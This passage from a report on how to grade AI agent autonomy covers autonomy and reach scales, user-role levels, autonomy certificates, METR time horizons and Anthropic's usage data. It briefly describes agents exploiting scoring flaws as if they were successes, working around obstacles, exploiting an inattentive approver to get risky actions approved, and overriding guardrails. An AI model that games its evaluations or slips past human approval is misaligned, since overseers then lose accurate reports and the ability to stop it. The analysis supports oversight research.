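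The paper's claim that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where it works is better supported. An assessor therefore has to grade each deployment, and regrade it when someone adds a tool. The prospecting robot also needs regrading when its owner fits a longer drill.

### Autonomy and reach apart

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose a simpler profile with two scales of five levels each. They adapted the scale for autonomy from Feng and colleagues, who had already separated autonomy from the tools an agent can use. The scale for reach, which Safin and Balta call "agency", is new:

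1. The system works only with the information it has been given.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but change nothing.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

The step from 4 to 5 depends on *reversibility*, and Safin and Balta insist that this is a property of the action, not of whoever approved it. If the prospecting robot's drill cuts a cable, the cable is equally broken whether the operator approved the spot or the robot chose it alone. Approval can make a bad hole less likely and affects who is responsible, but it doesn't make the hole easier to undo. A system that makes payments therefore has the highest level of reach even if a person must approve each one.

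Safin and Balta argue that designers can't set the scales independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the system's reach should shrink to what it can handle reliably by itself. A program that scans new laws and posts summaries can run almost on its own because it changes no official record. For a program that updates such records, they favour having a person start each step. They consider high autonomy with high reach the most valuable combination and the hardest to deploy.

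Designers can reduce reach without removing a tool. They can *fence* the tool so that it rejects requests outside set limits. A fenced drill would not turn outside a surveyed square, whatever the robot's planning software requested. They can also *stage* an action by putting a draft before the final step. The robot could spray paint on its chosen spots on Monday and drill them on Tuesday, after someone has inspected them. Staging makes the first step easy to undo, but the hole is still permanent.

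One of Safin and Balta's examples shows that graders could disagree about reversibility. A public office used an AI system to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. When the system was confident, it sent the email without asking. Safin and Balta put sending at level 4, partly because the recipients could spot mistakes. But if a misdirected email contains someone's medical details, much of the harm happens when the wrong person reads it, and that can't be undone. Relying on the recipients' vigilance is also hard to reconcile with their principle, because vigilance is a fact about people, not the action. Level 5 seems a better grade for sending documents that contain personal data.

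### Comparing profiles and writing them into rules

Profiles are harder to compare than single levels, because one is clearly higher than another only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded, this rule ranks three of the six pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's car is above AlphaGo. Claude and the car can't be ranked against each other, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

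Separate scales are also awkward to put into law. Four scales with six grades each allow 1,296 profiles, and no legislature will write a duty for each. Researchers disagree about which scales to use. Lassiter and Bent, for example, organise their survey of agents around five dimensions, which include learning and staying consistent over time but not generality. A manufacturer could presumably favour whichever scheme made its product look least autonomous.

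Combining the grades into one score requires weights, and nobody has justified any. If all four functions count equally, the quarry robot scores 8 and the Mars robot 4. If acting counts five times as much as each of the others, the two tie at 16, and with any greater weight the Mars robot scores higher. The four-function model provides no basis for deciding whether a weight of five is too high.

The NIST group had the same problem. Huang and colleagues allowed only weights of zero and one until someone developed guidelines, but their example of a scoring tool gives one of two measures a weight of 1.2. It combines scores of 6 and 8 into 7.8 by dividing the weighted sum by two, the number of measures. An ordinary weighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, would be about 7.1. The group also left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total.

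Averages can also hide a weakness. A robot with poor perception can't carry out a complex mission safely however well it plans, and in such cases Huang and colleagues recommend taking the lower score instead of the average. They give three sets of scores for mission, environment and independence that each total 15: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; 7, 2 and 6. The second describes a simple job that a machine does with little human involvement, while the third describes a complex job on easy ground, so they would need different supervision. The group generally thought a single index was too simple, and the example supports that view.

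A rule can avoid weights by setting a limit on each scale. Safin and Balta point out that the law already works somewhat like this, since data-protection rules restrict what a system may access and other rules reserve certain decisions for people. A quarry could forbid drilling below half a metre and separately require that someone can intervene whenever people are inside the fence. An inspector can check either limit without knowing the rest of the profile. A supplier can't make up for exceeding one limit by scoring low on another scale, as it could with a weighted total.

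A fixed limit on one scale can be too strict or too loose, because what is safe on that scale depends on the others. A rule that no robot may choose its own sites while out of contact would stop a harmless machine from choosing where to measure ground temperature, while a looser rule would let a robot drill beside a pipeline unsupervised. Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as curves, with less autonomy acceptable as reach increases, but they give no numbers. A lawmaker could approximate the curves with conditions. A system that only reads data could run alone, one whose actions are easy to undo would need somebody able to intervene, and one whose actions are hard to undo would need approval first.

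Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as harmful. That is as much a judgement as choosing a weight, but it is easier to see and argue about. Drilling a hole is irreversible, but one more hole in a quarry does almost no harm unless there is a cable under it. A sensible rule would let the quarry robot choose where to drill on ground that a surveyor has cleared and make it wait for approval everywhere else.

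## Grading autonomy by the role left to the person

A rule that the quarry robot must wait for approval on uncleared ground also defines the operator's role, because the operator must be able to say no. Some researchers grade autonomy by what the person using a system can still do. Feng and colleagues make the main argument for this approach. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent that asks before every step or one that never asks, so the user's role shows the developer's decision about autonomy most clearly.

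*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems that ExxonMobil runs one level of autonomy below what they could handle. One supports engineers who review about 20,000 oil and gas field reports a year. It can plan an analysis and call software tools, but it may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. The other finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a person monitors it and approves the consequential repairs. The paper is evidence that a company can keep a system's autonomy below its capability, but it gives no accident figures, so it is not evidence that doing so prevents accidents.

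Users can sometimes choose the degree of autonomy themselves. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine operations with three settings: the software suggests actions, acts after approval, or automatically takes actions from a list of reversible ones. The mine can choose a different setting for each type of situation.

### Roles for the AI

An earlier scheme, in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), names the AI's role. The paper is mainly about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Its autonomy scale starts with no AI at level 0, followed by AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. A grammar checker is a tool, and a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. More capable AI makes the higher levels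 possible, but designers and users still choose among them, and may have good reasons to choose level 0, for example in a driving test.

Feng and colleagues built on this approach but named their levels after the user's role instead of the AI's, which makes the two schemes easy to confuse. Both include a consultant, but this is the AI at Morris and colleagues' level 2 and the user at Feng and colleagues' level 3. The schemes also differ at level 5, the top level, in a way that matters for control. Morris and colleagues assume that the AI knows when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues define the level as one where people cannot contribute even if they want to.

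### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The equivalent for the prospecting robot might be an order to find copper in the northern field, with the radio working.

**Level 1, operator.** The user plans, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. A research agent might suggest search terms, but the user decides whether to look for reports or data first. In the field, the operator drives the robot from patch to patch. The robot may flag a promising rock, but it drills only on command.

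**Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan, and they divide the work. The robot might survey the eastern half of the field while the operator examines pictures of the western half. The operator can rewrite the plan or take the joystick at any moment, but the robot may now act without a command.

**Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The robot might ask a geologist whether a green stain is worth a hole. She can pause it or tell it to avoid a slope, but she may not be able to steer it herself. Losing direct control matters more with a robot than with a research agent, because a user who can't edit the agent's report can write another, but a geologist has to pause the robot before it reaches a ditch.

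**Level 4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The robot now chooses its own route and patches, then asks for approval before it drills. The operator can refuse a hole but no longer gets a regular chance to shape the plan, which the agent displays without inviting comments.

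**At level 5, the user is an observer** who can read the activity log but whose only control is an emergency off switch. An operator who dislikes the next hole can only allow it or shut down the whole robot. A level 5 agent also works around obstacles instead of reporting them, so a robot that met a locked gate might look for a gap in the fence.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for tasks so complex that a person's involvement would worsen the result, but a robot in a quarry fits neither exception.

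Feng and colleagues require an off switch only at level 5, but the other levels need one too, because being able to approve a hole doesn't let the operator stop the drill.

### The levels applied to real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the five levels to describe 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. Many products needed a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent, for example, ran from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, were at levels 1 to 3 while a business was setting them up and at level 5 once events could trigger them automatically.

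The index also recorded whether users could stop each agent. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that ran autonomously had none documented, including Breeze, which was at level 5, where a stop is the only control the user is supposed to keep. HubSpot may have had a stop that it didn't document, since Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and corrections from companies. Grading by role still has a practical advantage, because an inspector who knows an agent's level also knows which control to look for. This isn't true when levels are defined by how hard a task the system can do.

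### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should check a developer's claim about an agent's level and issue an *autonomy certificate*. The certificate would state the highest level at which the agent can operate, given its technical specifications and the environment it works in. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

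To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which has to show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An autonomy case is modelled on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

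A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though a minor update might take less time. The prospecting robot would need a new certificate if its maker updated the planning software or its owner moved it from the quarry to the desert. Each time the robot drove behind the ridge and lost radio contact, the certificate's validity would depend on whether the issuer had counted lost contact as part of the environment.

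A claim that a robot's autonomy is "no higher" than a given level is hard to prove by testing. Suppose an issuer watches the robot make 300 decisions that require approval, and it requests approval every time. If the trials are independent and typical of real work, the issuer can be 95% confident only that the robot skips fewer than about 1% of approvals. A robot that makes 20 such decisions a day could still skip one every five days. A developer could make a stronger case by wiring the drill so that it has no power until the operator's console sends approval.

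The mining prototype had no such second barrier. Its settings sent irreversible and safety-critical actions to a human dispatcher, but the independent layer of safety rules existed only in the design for a fuller version. A wrong setting could therefore have allowed an irreversible action without sending it to the dispatcher.

Certificates are also supposed to help people combine agents from different developers. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. But this use exposes a serious gap, because Feng and colleagues count an AI as a possible user. If ten prospecting robots move only on command from a planning program, all ten could have level 1 certificates with no person involved. A certificate meant to support human control would have to state whether the user is a person. It should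 also grade the planner and robots together, much as Zheng and colleagues assess the capability of a whole group of agents rather than of each one.

### Assisted evaluation

Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as Lassiter and Bent observe, and these usually have the agent work alone. Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI. The evaluators first choose a success threshold, T, and then proceed as follows:

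1. They run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with the help typical of level 4, such as approvals and refusals.
3. They keep increasing the help, one level at a time, until the agent reaches T.
4. They use a log of the help given in the successful round to assign the level.

In an invented example, evaluators send the prospecting robot to 20 test plots. It succeeds on a plot if it brings up a usable sample without hitting a buried pipe. T is 90%, or 18 plots.

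| Round | Help available | Successful plots | Reaches T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (level 5) | 11 of 20 (55%) | No |
| 2 | Approvals and refusals (level 4) | 15 of 20 (75%) | No |
| 3 | Advice on where to drill as well (level 3) | 18 of 20 (90%) | Yes |

The robot is at level 3. Evaluators who had guessed this could have saved a round by starting at level 3, which it would pass, and then trying level 4, which it would fail. Evaluators who start by giving an agent no help need five rounds to establish that it is at level 1.

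The result depends heavily on the threshold T. The same robot would be at level 4 with a threshold of 75% and at level 5 with one of 50%. Twenty plots are also too few, because a robot that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run would still reach 18 out of 20 about one time in five.

### The help a system needs and the help it seeks

A larger problem is that Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a matter of design, and the procedure doesn't quite measure that. They say an evaluation should measure the involvement that the agent requests, but the procedure measures the least help the agent needs to succeed. An agent can need much less help than it requests, or much more.

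Suppose a very capable robot asks a geologist about every hole, waits an hour for a reply, and then uses its own judgement. Its maker designed it for level 3. In the first round nobody replies, so it goes ahead, succeeds on 19 plots and is graded level 5.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the robot in the table can receive advice but is built never to ask for anything. It fails on nine of the 20 plots when it works alone, but it passes in round 3 because the evaluators volunteer advice, so it gets a 3. An owner who reads "level 3" expects the robot to consult somebody. In the desert nobody volunteers advice, and the robot keeps drilling bad holes without asking for help.

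Other tests also confuse failure with dependence. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) scores agents from 1 to 5 by how much steering they needed, but gives a 1 to any agent that clearly didn't finish. An agent that worked without steering and failed therefore gets the lowest autonomy score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) avoids this confusion by explicitly defining autonomy as a capability, namely the most complex kind of task that an agent can reliably complete from start to finish.

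An evaluator could grade the design by keeping the available help fixed and logging when the robot asks for it. They should also refuse some requests and leave others unanswered. A robot that drills after its request is refused is not at level 4, however good its samples are.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on such logs. The logs record whether a person handed each task to the agent, whether the agent consulted anyone, and whether the person and agent worked on it together. Evaluators can keep scoring after release, so they could notice if an agent gradually stopped consulting people. Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in a simulated beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs. More autonomy helped companies near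 the brewery and hurt those near the customer. The researchers conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. The result fits that view, but it comes from one simulation, and a company's costs depend on its position in the chain as well as on how capable its agent is.

### When level 4 turns into level 5

Even a correct grade for the design may not describe what the system does. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Suppose the prospecting robot must ask before drilling near a buried cable, but the cable is missing from its map. It drills without asking, and so exercises level 5 autonomy for that hole although it is permitted only level 4.

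The person can fail too. If the operator says yes to every hole without looking at the picture, the robot drills the same holes it would have drilled at level 5. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about tests of whether an AI can earn money by itself. An agent that needs only a simple yes to proceed poses similar risks to one that succeeds alone, even though it looks less dangerous. They also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive approver to get increasingly risky actions approved.

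Levels 4 and 5 still differ even when the approver is careless. If the operator falls asleep, a level 4 robot that works as designed stops at the next hole and waits, while a level 5 robot carries on. Level 4 therefore protects against an absent operator, but not against one who is awake and not paying attention.

### From levels to risk tiers

Zheng and colleagues object that the five roles come with no procedure for choosing among them or weighing the consequences of each choice. In their own procedure, a company first assesses a system's capabilities, which determine the highest level of autonomy it could be allowed. Reviewers then lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

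Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, made the roles one part of a risk assessment for organisations that build their own agents. The assessor picks the level that best fits the agent. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how many people it could harm and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or level 5 alone, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. The suggested controls for Tier 2 include a kill switch, and those for Tier 3 include validation by a third party.

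In the worked examples, Liu and colleagues place robots and other physical agents in Tier 3. They put these agents at autonomy level 5 in the riskiest case, but also give them a 3 for the scale of possible harm and a 3 for irreversibility. A drilling robot with those two scores would stay in Tier 3 even if an operator approved every hole. All seven types of agent in the examples would keep the same tier if the autonomy level were left out. A system that only advises people, at levels 1 to 2, is in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data, while an agent that makes purchases at level 3 is in Tier 2.

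The level affects an agent's tier when the agent is otherwise fairly safe. A robot that only measures ground temperature would be in Tier 3 at level 5, alongside the drilling robot, but its owner could move it to Tier 2 by adding an approval step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and captures only one moment. Unlike a certificate, their framework doesn't require an outside body to confirm the level, so the owner would get the lower tier even if the person approving the measurements never looked at them.

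## Grading autonomy by what a system does unaided

A console log can show that an operator is approving requests without looking at the pictures. If the operator approved each of the last 200 holes within a second of the request, the owner can hardly claim that a person chose where to drill. A level or role in a design document would not reveal this, because it describes how the designers meant the system to work. The risk depends on both what the system can do alone and what it does alone, and researchers have begun to measure both.

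Measurement can also catch a maker's honest mistakes. A maker may believe that its robot asks before every risky hole, but only trials or logs can show how often the robot misjudges a risk. The drawback is that a system usually has to act before anyone can grade it, so the robot may make a bad hole first.

### The longest task a model can finish

The best-known measure of what AI models can do alone is METR's *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

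METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools but without help. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which P is one half.

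An owner who leaves a robot alone beside a pipeline needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures give a b of two-thirds, which puts the horizon for 99% success at tasks that take a person under a minute. This extrapolation is crude, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate one would need many more very short tasks. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the true curve is less regular than the formula implies.

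METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

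The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are the main difficulty. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) released in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under various assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator who attached duties to a ten-hour horizon could not reliably tell which models had reached it.

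Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, though METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". It is easier to check whether a prospecting robot has crossed a boulder field than whether a valley deserves another month of drilling.

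Some apparent successes are also false. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A robot scored by the number of samples it collects could do the same by filling its tubes with loose gravel, and an owner who only counted tubes would conclude that it worked well unaided.

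The time horizon measures capability. The system gets no human help during the test, and the test has no real-world consequences. An owner can permit more or less autonomy than the horizon would justify, so the horizon is most useful as a check on over-trust. If a robot can reliably do only an hour's work, its owner shouldn't send it behind the ridge with a week's work.

### Research done without help

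Success on prepared tests may not carry over to ordinary work, so AI companies also track how many of their in-house research tasks agents complete alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents had a 79% success rate at checking training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

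OpenAI's percentage leaves out work that researchers never delegated. A company using the same agents could get a very different figure if it measured how much of all its work a person had contributed to.

A single robot could produce both kinds of number. Suppose an operator steers a robot through 80 of the 100 holes its owner wants and delegates the other 20. The robot finishes 10 of those alone and needs help with the other 10. It has then completed 50% of its delegated holes unaided, and a person has contributed to 90% of all the holes.

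Anthropic's definition differs from OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic found Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. A ranking of the two companies by these percentages would mostly reflect the difference in their definitions.

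A system can also finish a task unaided but do it badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Such a model may need little help during the work but a lot of checking afterwards, which a measure of unaided completion can easily miss.

### How people use agents in practice

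Anthropic's February 2026 study of its agents in use drew data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but there Anthropic could examine only single *tool calls*, such as running a program or sending a message, without seeing how they fitted together.

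A turn in Claude Code ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose to over 45 minutes by early January, then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday, perhaps with more routine work. Turn length can therefore change with who uses an agent and for what, even if the agent stays the same.

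Experienced users used automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users, and they interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This explanation is reasonable, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

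Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, which is like the robot asking which patch the geologist prefers. Only 11% were to get approval before acting, like the robot asking to start the drill. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

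Claude scored 998,481 API tool calls for risk and autonomy. Most were low-risk, but a few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy, such as planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy). Anthropic suspects that many of these were security tests. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible.

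People were less involved in harder work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for complex goals, such as writing a compiler. This is compatible with Claude asking more questions on complex tasks, because an agent can ask more questions in total and still take more actions between them.

The study has serious limits. It covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in most fields. Claude did the scoring, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%. But a customer may review an agent's work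 later, where Anthropic can't see it. Long jobs with many tool calls also count for more in the sample than short ones.

The API data show each action in isolation, which is probably their biggest limit for grading risk. Turning the robot, lowering its drill and starting the motor are usually harmless. They are dangerous only in a sequence that ends above a cable, and scoring each action separately would miss that.

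Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The average was about five for users whom Claude rated as novices and about twelve for those it rated as experts. A user who writes one precise instruction may therefore seem less involved than one who writes five vague ones, but probably has more control over the result.

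### Reading an agent's code

Watching agents at work is slow and expensive, and tests of dangerous agents can themselves do harm. Inspectors can avoid both problems by reading the code that connects a model to its tools. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

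- the actions it can take
- the environment it runs in, such as a sealed-off part of the computer
- whether its exchanges between agents have a fixed order or a limit
- how often it consults a person
- what records a user can see

The first two concern impact, which is close to reach, and the other three concern oversight.

A single setting often decides a grade. AutoGen lets a developer choose whether an agent seeks human input always, never, or only about when to end the job. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade on human consultation, and eight got it on actions because they could run any code they wrote. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so a framework's maintainers can change how much oversight many agents get by changing a default.

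The names of settings can mislead, though. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay if no one answers. This resembles Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where the system acts unless the human objects in time. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without any human input.

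The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which AutoGen's settings don't cover. This is a significant weakness because an agent's risk depends at least as much on what it can do as on how often it asks a person.

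An inspector could read the prospecting robot's code in an afternoon and confirm, without any drilling, that every command to the drill needs the operator's approval. Code inspection is therefore a good way to check permitted autonomy. But Cihon and colleagues' code-inspection method misses behaviour that appears only when the agent is running, so it can't show whether the robot recognises a risky hole or whether the operator looks at the pictures.

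### Difficulty, running time and human involvement

These measures are easy to confuse because several are lengths of time. METR's hours are the time a person would need for a task, and METR stresses that they are not the time an agent can work alone. Anthropic's minutes are the agent's running time. The approval, interruption and decision figures cover how much a person took part along the way, which neither time measure shows.

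Two hypothetical prospecting robots show how far these measures can diverge. One records the ground temperature every hour for a month, and the other plans a drilling campaign.

| Measure | Temperature robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, in human working time | A minute for each reading | A week |
| Running time | 30 days | 20 minutes |
| Human involvement | None | A geologist approves each site |

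The temperature robot's 720 readings over a month don't make up one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them up. By the same rule, the robot does a one-minute task 720 times.

The temperature robot is more autonomous, since it acts for a month without anybody. It is also less worrying, at least while it carries only a thermometer. The planning robot is far more capable, and if its owner removed the geologist's approval, its autonomy would immediately increase sharply with no change in its difficulty score. A useful grade would use human involvement as the measure of autonomy and list difficulty and running time beside it. Running time matters for supervision because it shows how long the robot may go without anyone checking on it.

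### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It partly relies on comparing METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the difference in speed between agents and people could account for the whole gap. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and an agent seven times as fast would take about 43 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

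Data from Anthropic's staff are somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged both the difficulty and the success, and the models were improving at the same time, so the figures don't show how much autonomy the earlier models could have handled.

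Some unused autonomy is a safety margin, although the term "overhang" makes it sound like waste. ExxonMobil deliberately runs its systems one level below what they could handle. An owner whose robot succeeds at half of its long jobs has a good reason to keep approving the holes.

The overhang matters for grades set at release because exercised autonomy can rise afterwards without any change to the model. Suppose a maker tests its robot with new owners, who approve every hole, and labels it "person in the loop". After fifty trips, many turn on automatic approval, which was in the menu from the start, and the label is then wrong for those owners. A grade set at release should therefore reflect the most autonomy that the settings allow. Feng and colleagues proposed autonomy certificates that would do this. Such a grade will overstate how much autonomy cautious owners allow, but overstating is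 safer than understating when the grade decides how good a kill switch has to be.

Capability can also change quickly if the maker replaces the model. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. Under the same permissions, a robot with the newer model might attempt longer jobs and ask fewer questions. This is a good reason for a new model to invalidate an autonomy certificate.

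Between such changes, only monitoring can reveal that owners are supervising their robots less. A rule could require a new grade once the share of holes drilled without approval passed a set limit. Anthropic recommends that developers invest in monitoring after release, but it can't follow its customers' agents through a whole job because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. The company that deploys an agent can usually follow the whole job, because it runs the software that makes the requests. A duty to keep logs would therefore suit the deployer better than the model's developer.

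## How much autonomy human control allows

An owner can see from logs how much a robot does alone, but not how much it should do alone, which depends partly on what control is. Some researchers treat control as whatever people have not yet handed over to the machine, and others as a separate feature of the design. Philosophers have defined it by whether the machine's behaviour responds to human reasons, and an economist might weigh the cost of checking against the harm it prevents.

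### Control as what people have not handed over

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people lose control as a system gains autonomy, and that developers should not build systems at the top level. They grade an agent by how much its AI model decides within the surrounding program. The last column of the table applies their levels to the prospecting robot.

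| Level | What people control | What the system controls | The robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing | Writes captions for photographs |
| Router | How each function works | When it runs | Chooses between driving on and stopping |
| Tool call | What the program does | How it does it | Sets the depth and speed of a hole |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how | Plans a day of driving and drilling |
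| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything | Writes and runs new software for the drill |

Mitchell and colleagues sorted the benefits and harms that people attribute to agents under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each changes from level to level. At the tool-call level, an inaccurate model may use the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one mistake leads to others, so a robot that misreads its position may plan all of a day's holes in the wrong field. Actions that are safe individually can also be harmful together.

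Some benefits also grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and, if it is accurate, save more time. Mitchell and colleagues therefore accept semi-autonomous agents and oppose only full autonomy. Developers choose what code a semi-autonomous agent can run and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code, which could open a security hole that nobody foresaw or override a guardrail. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset these risks.

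The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good argument for human review before an irreversible act, at least when there is time for it. But it doesn't show that risk rises with each level of autonomy, and the paper has no accident rates that would. We also can't infer from one case where people caught a machine's error how often people cause accidents that a machine would have avoided.

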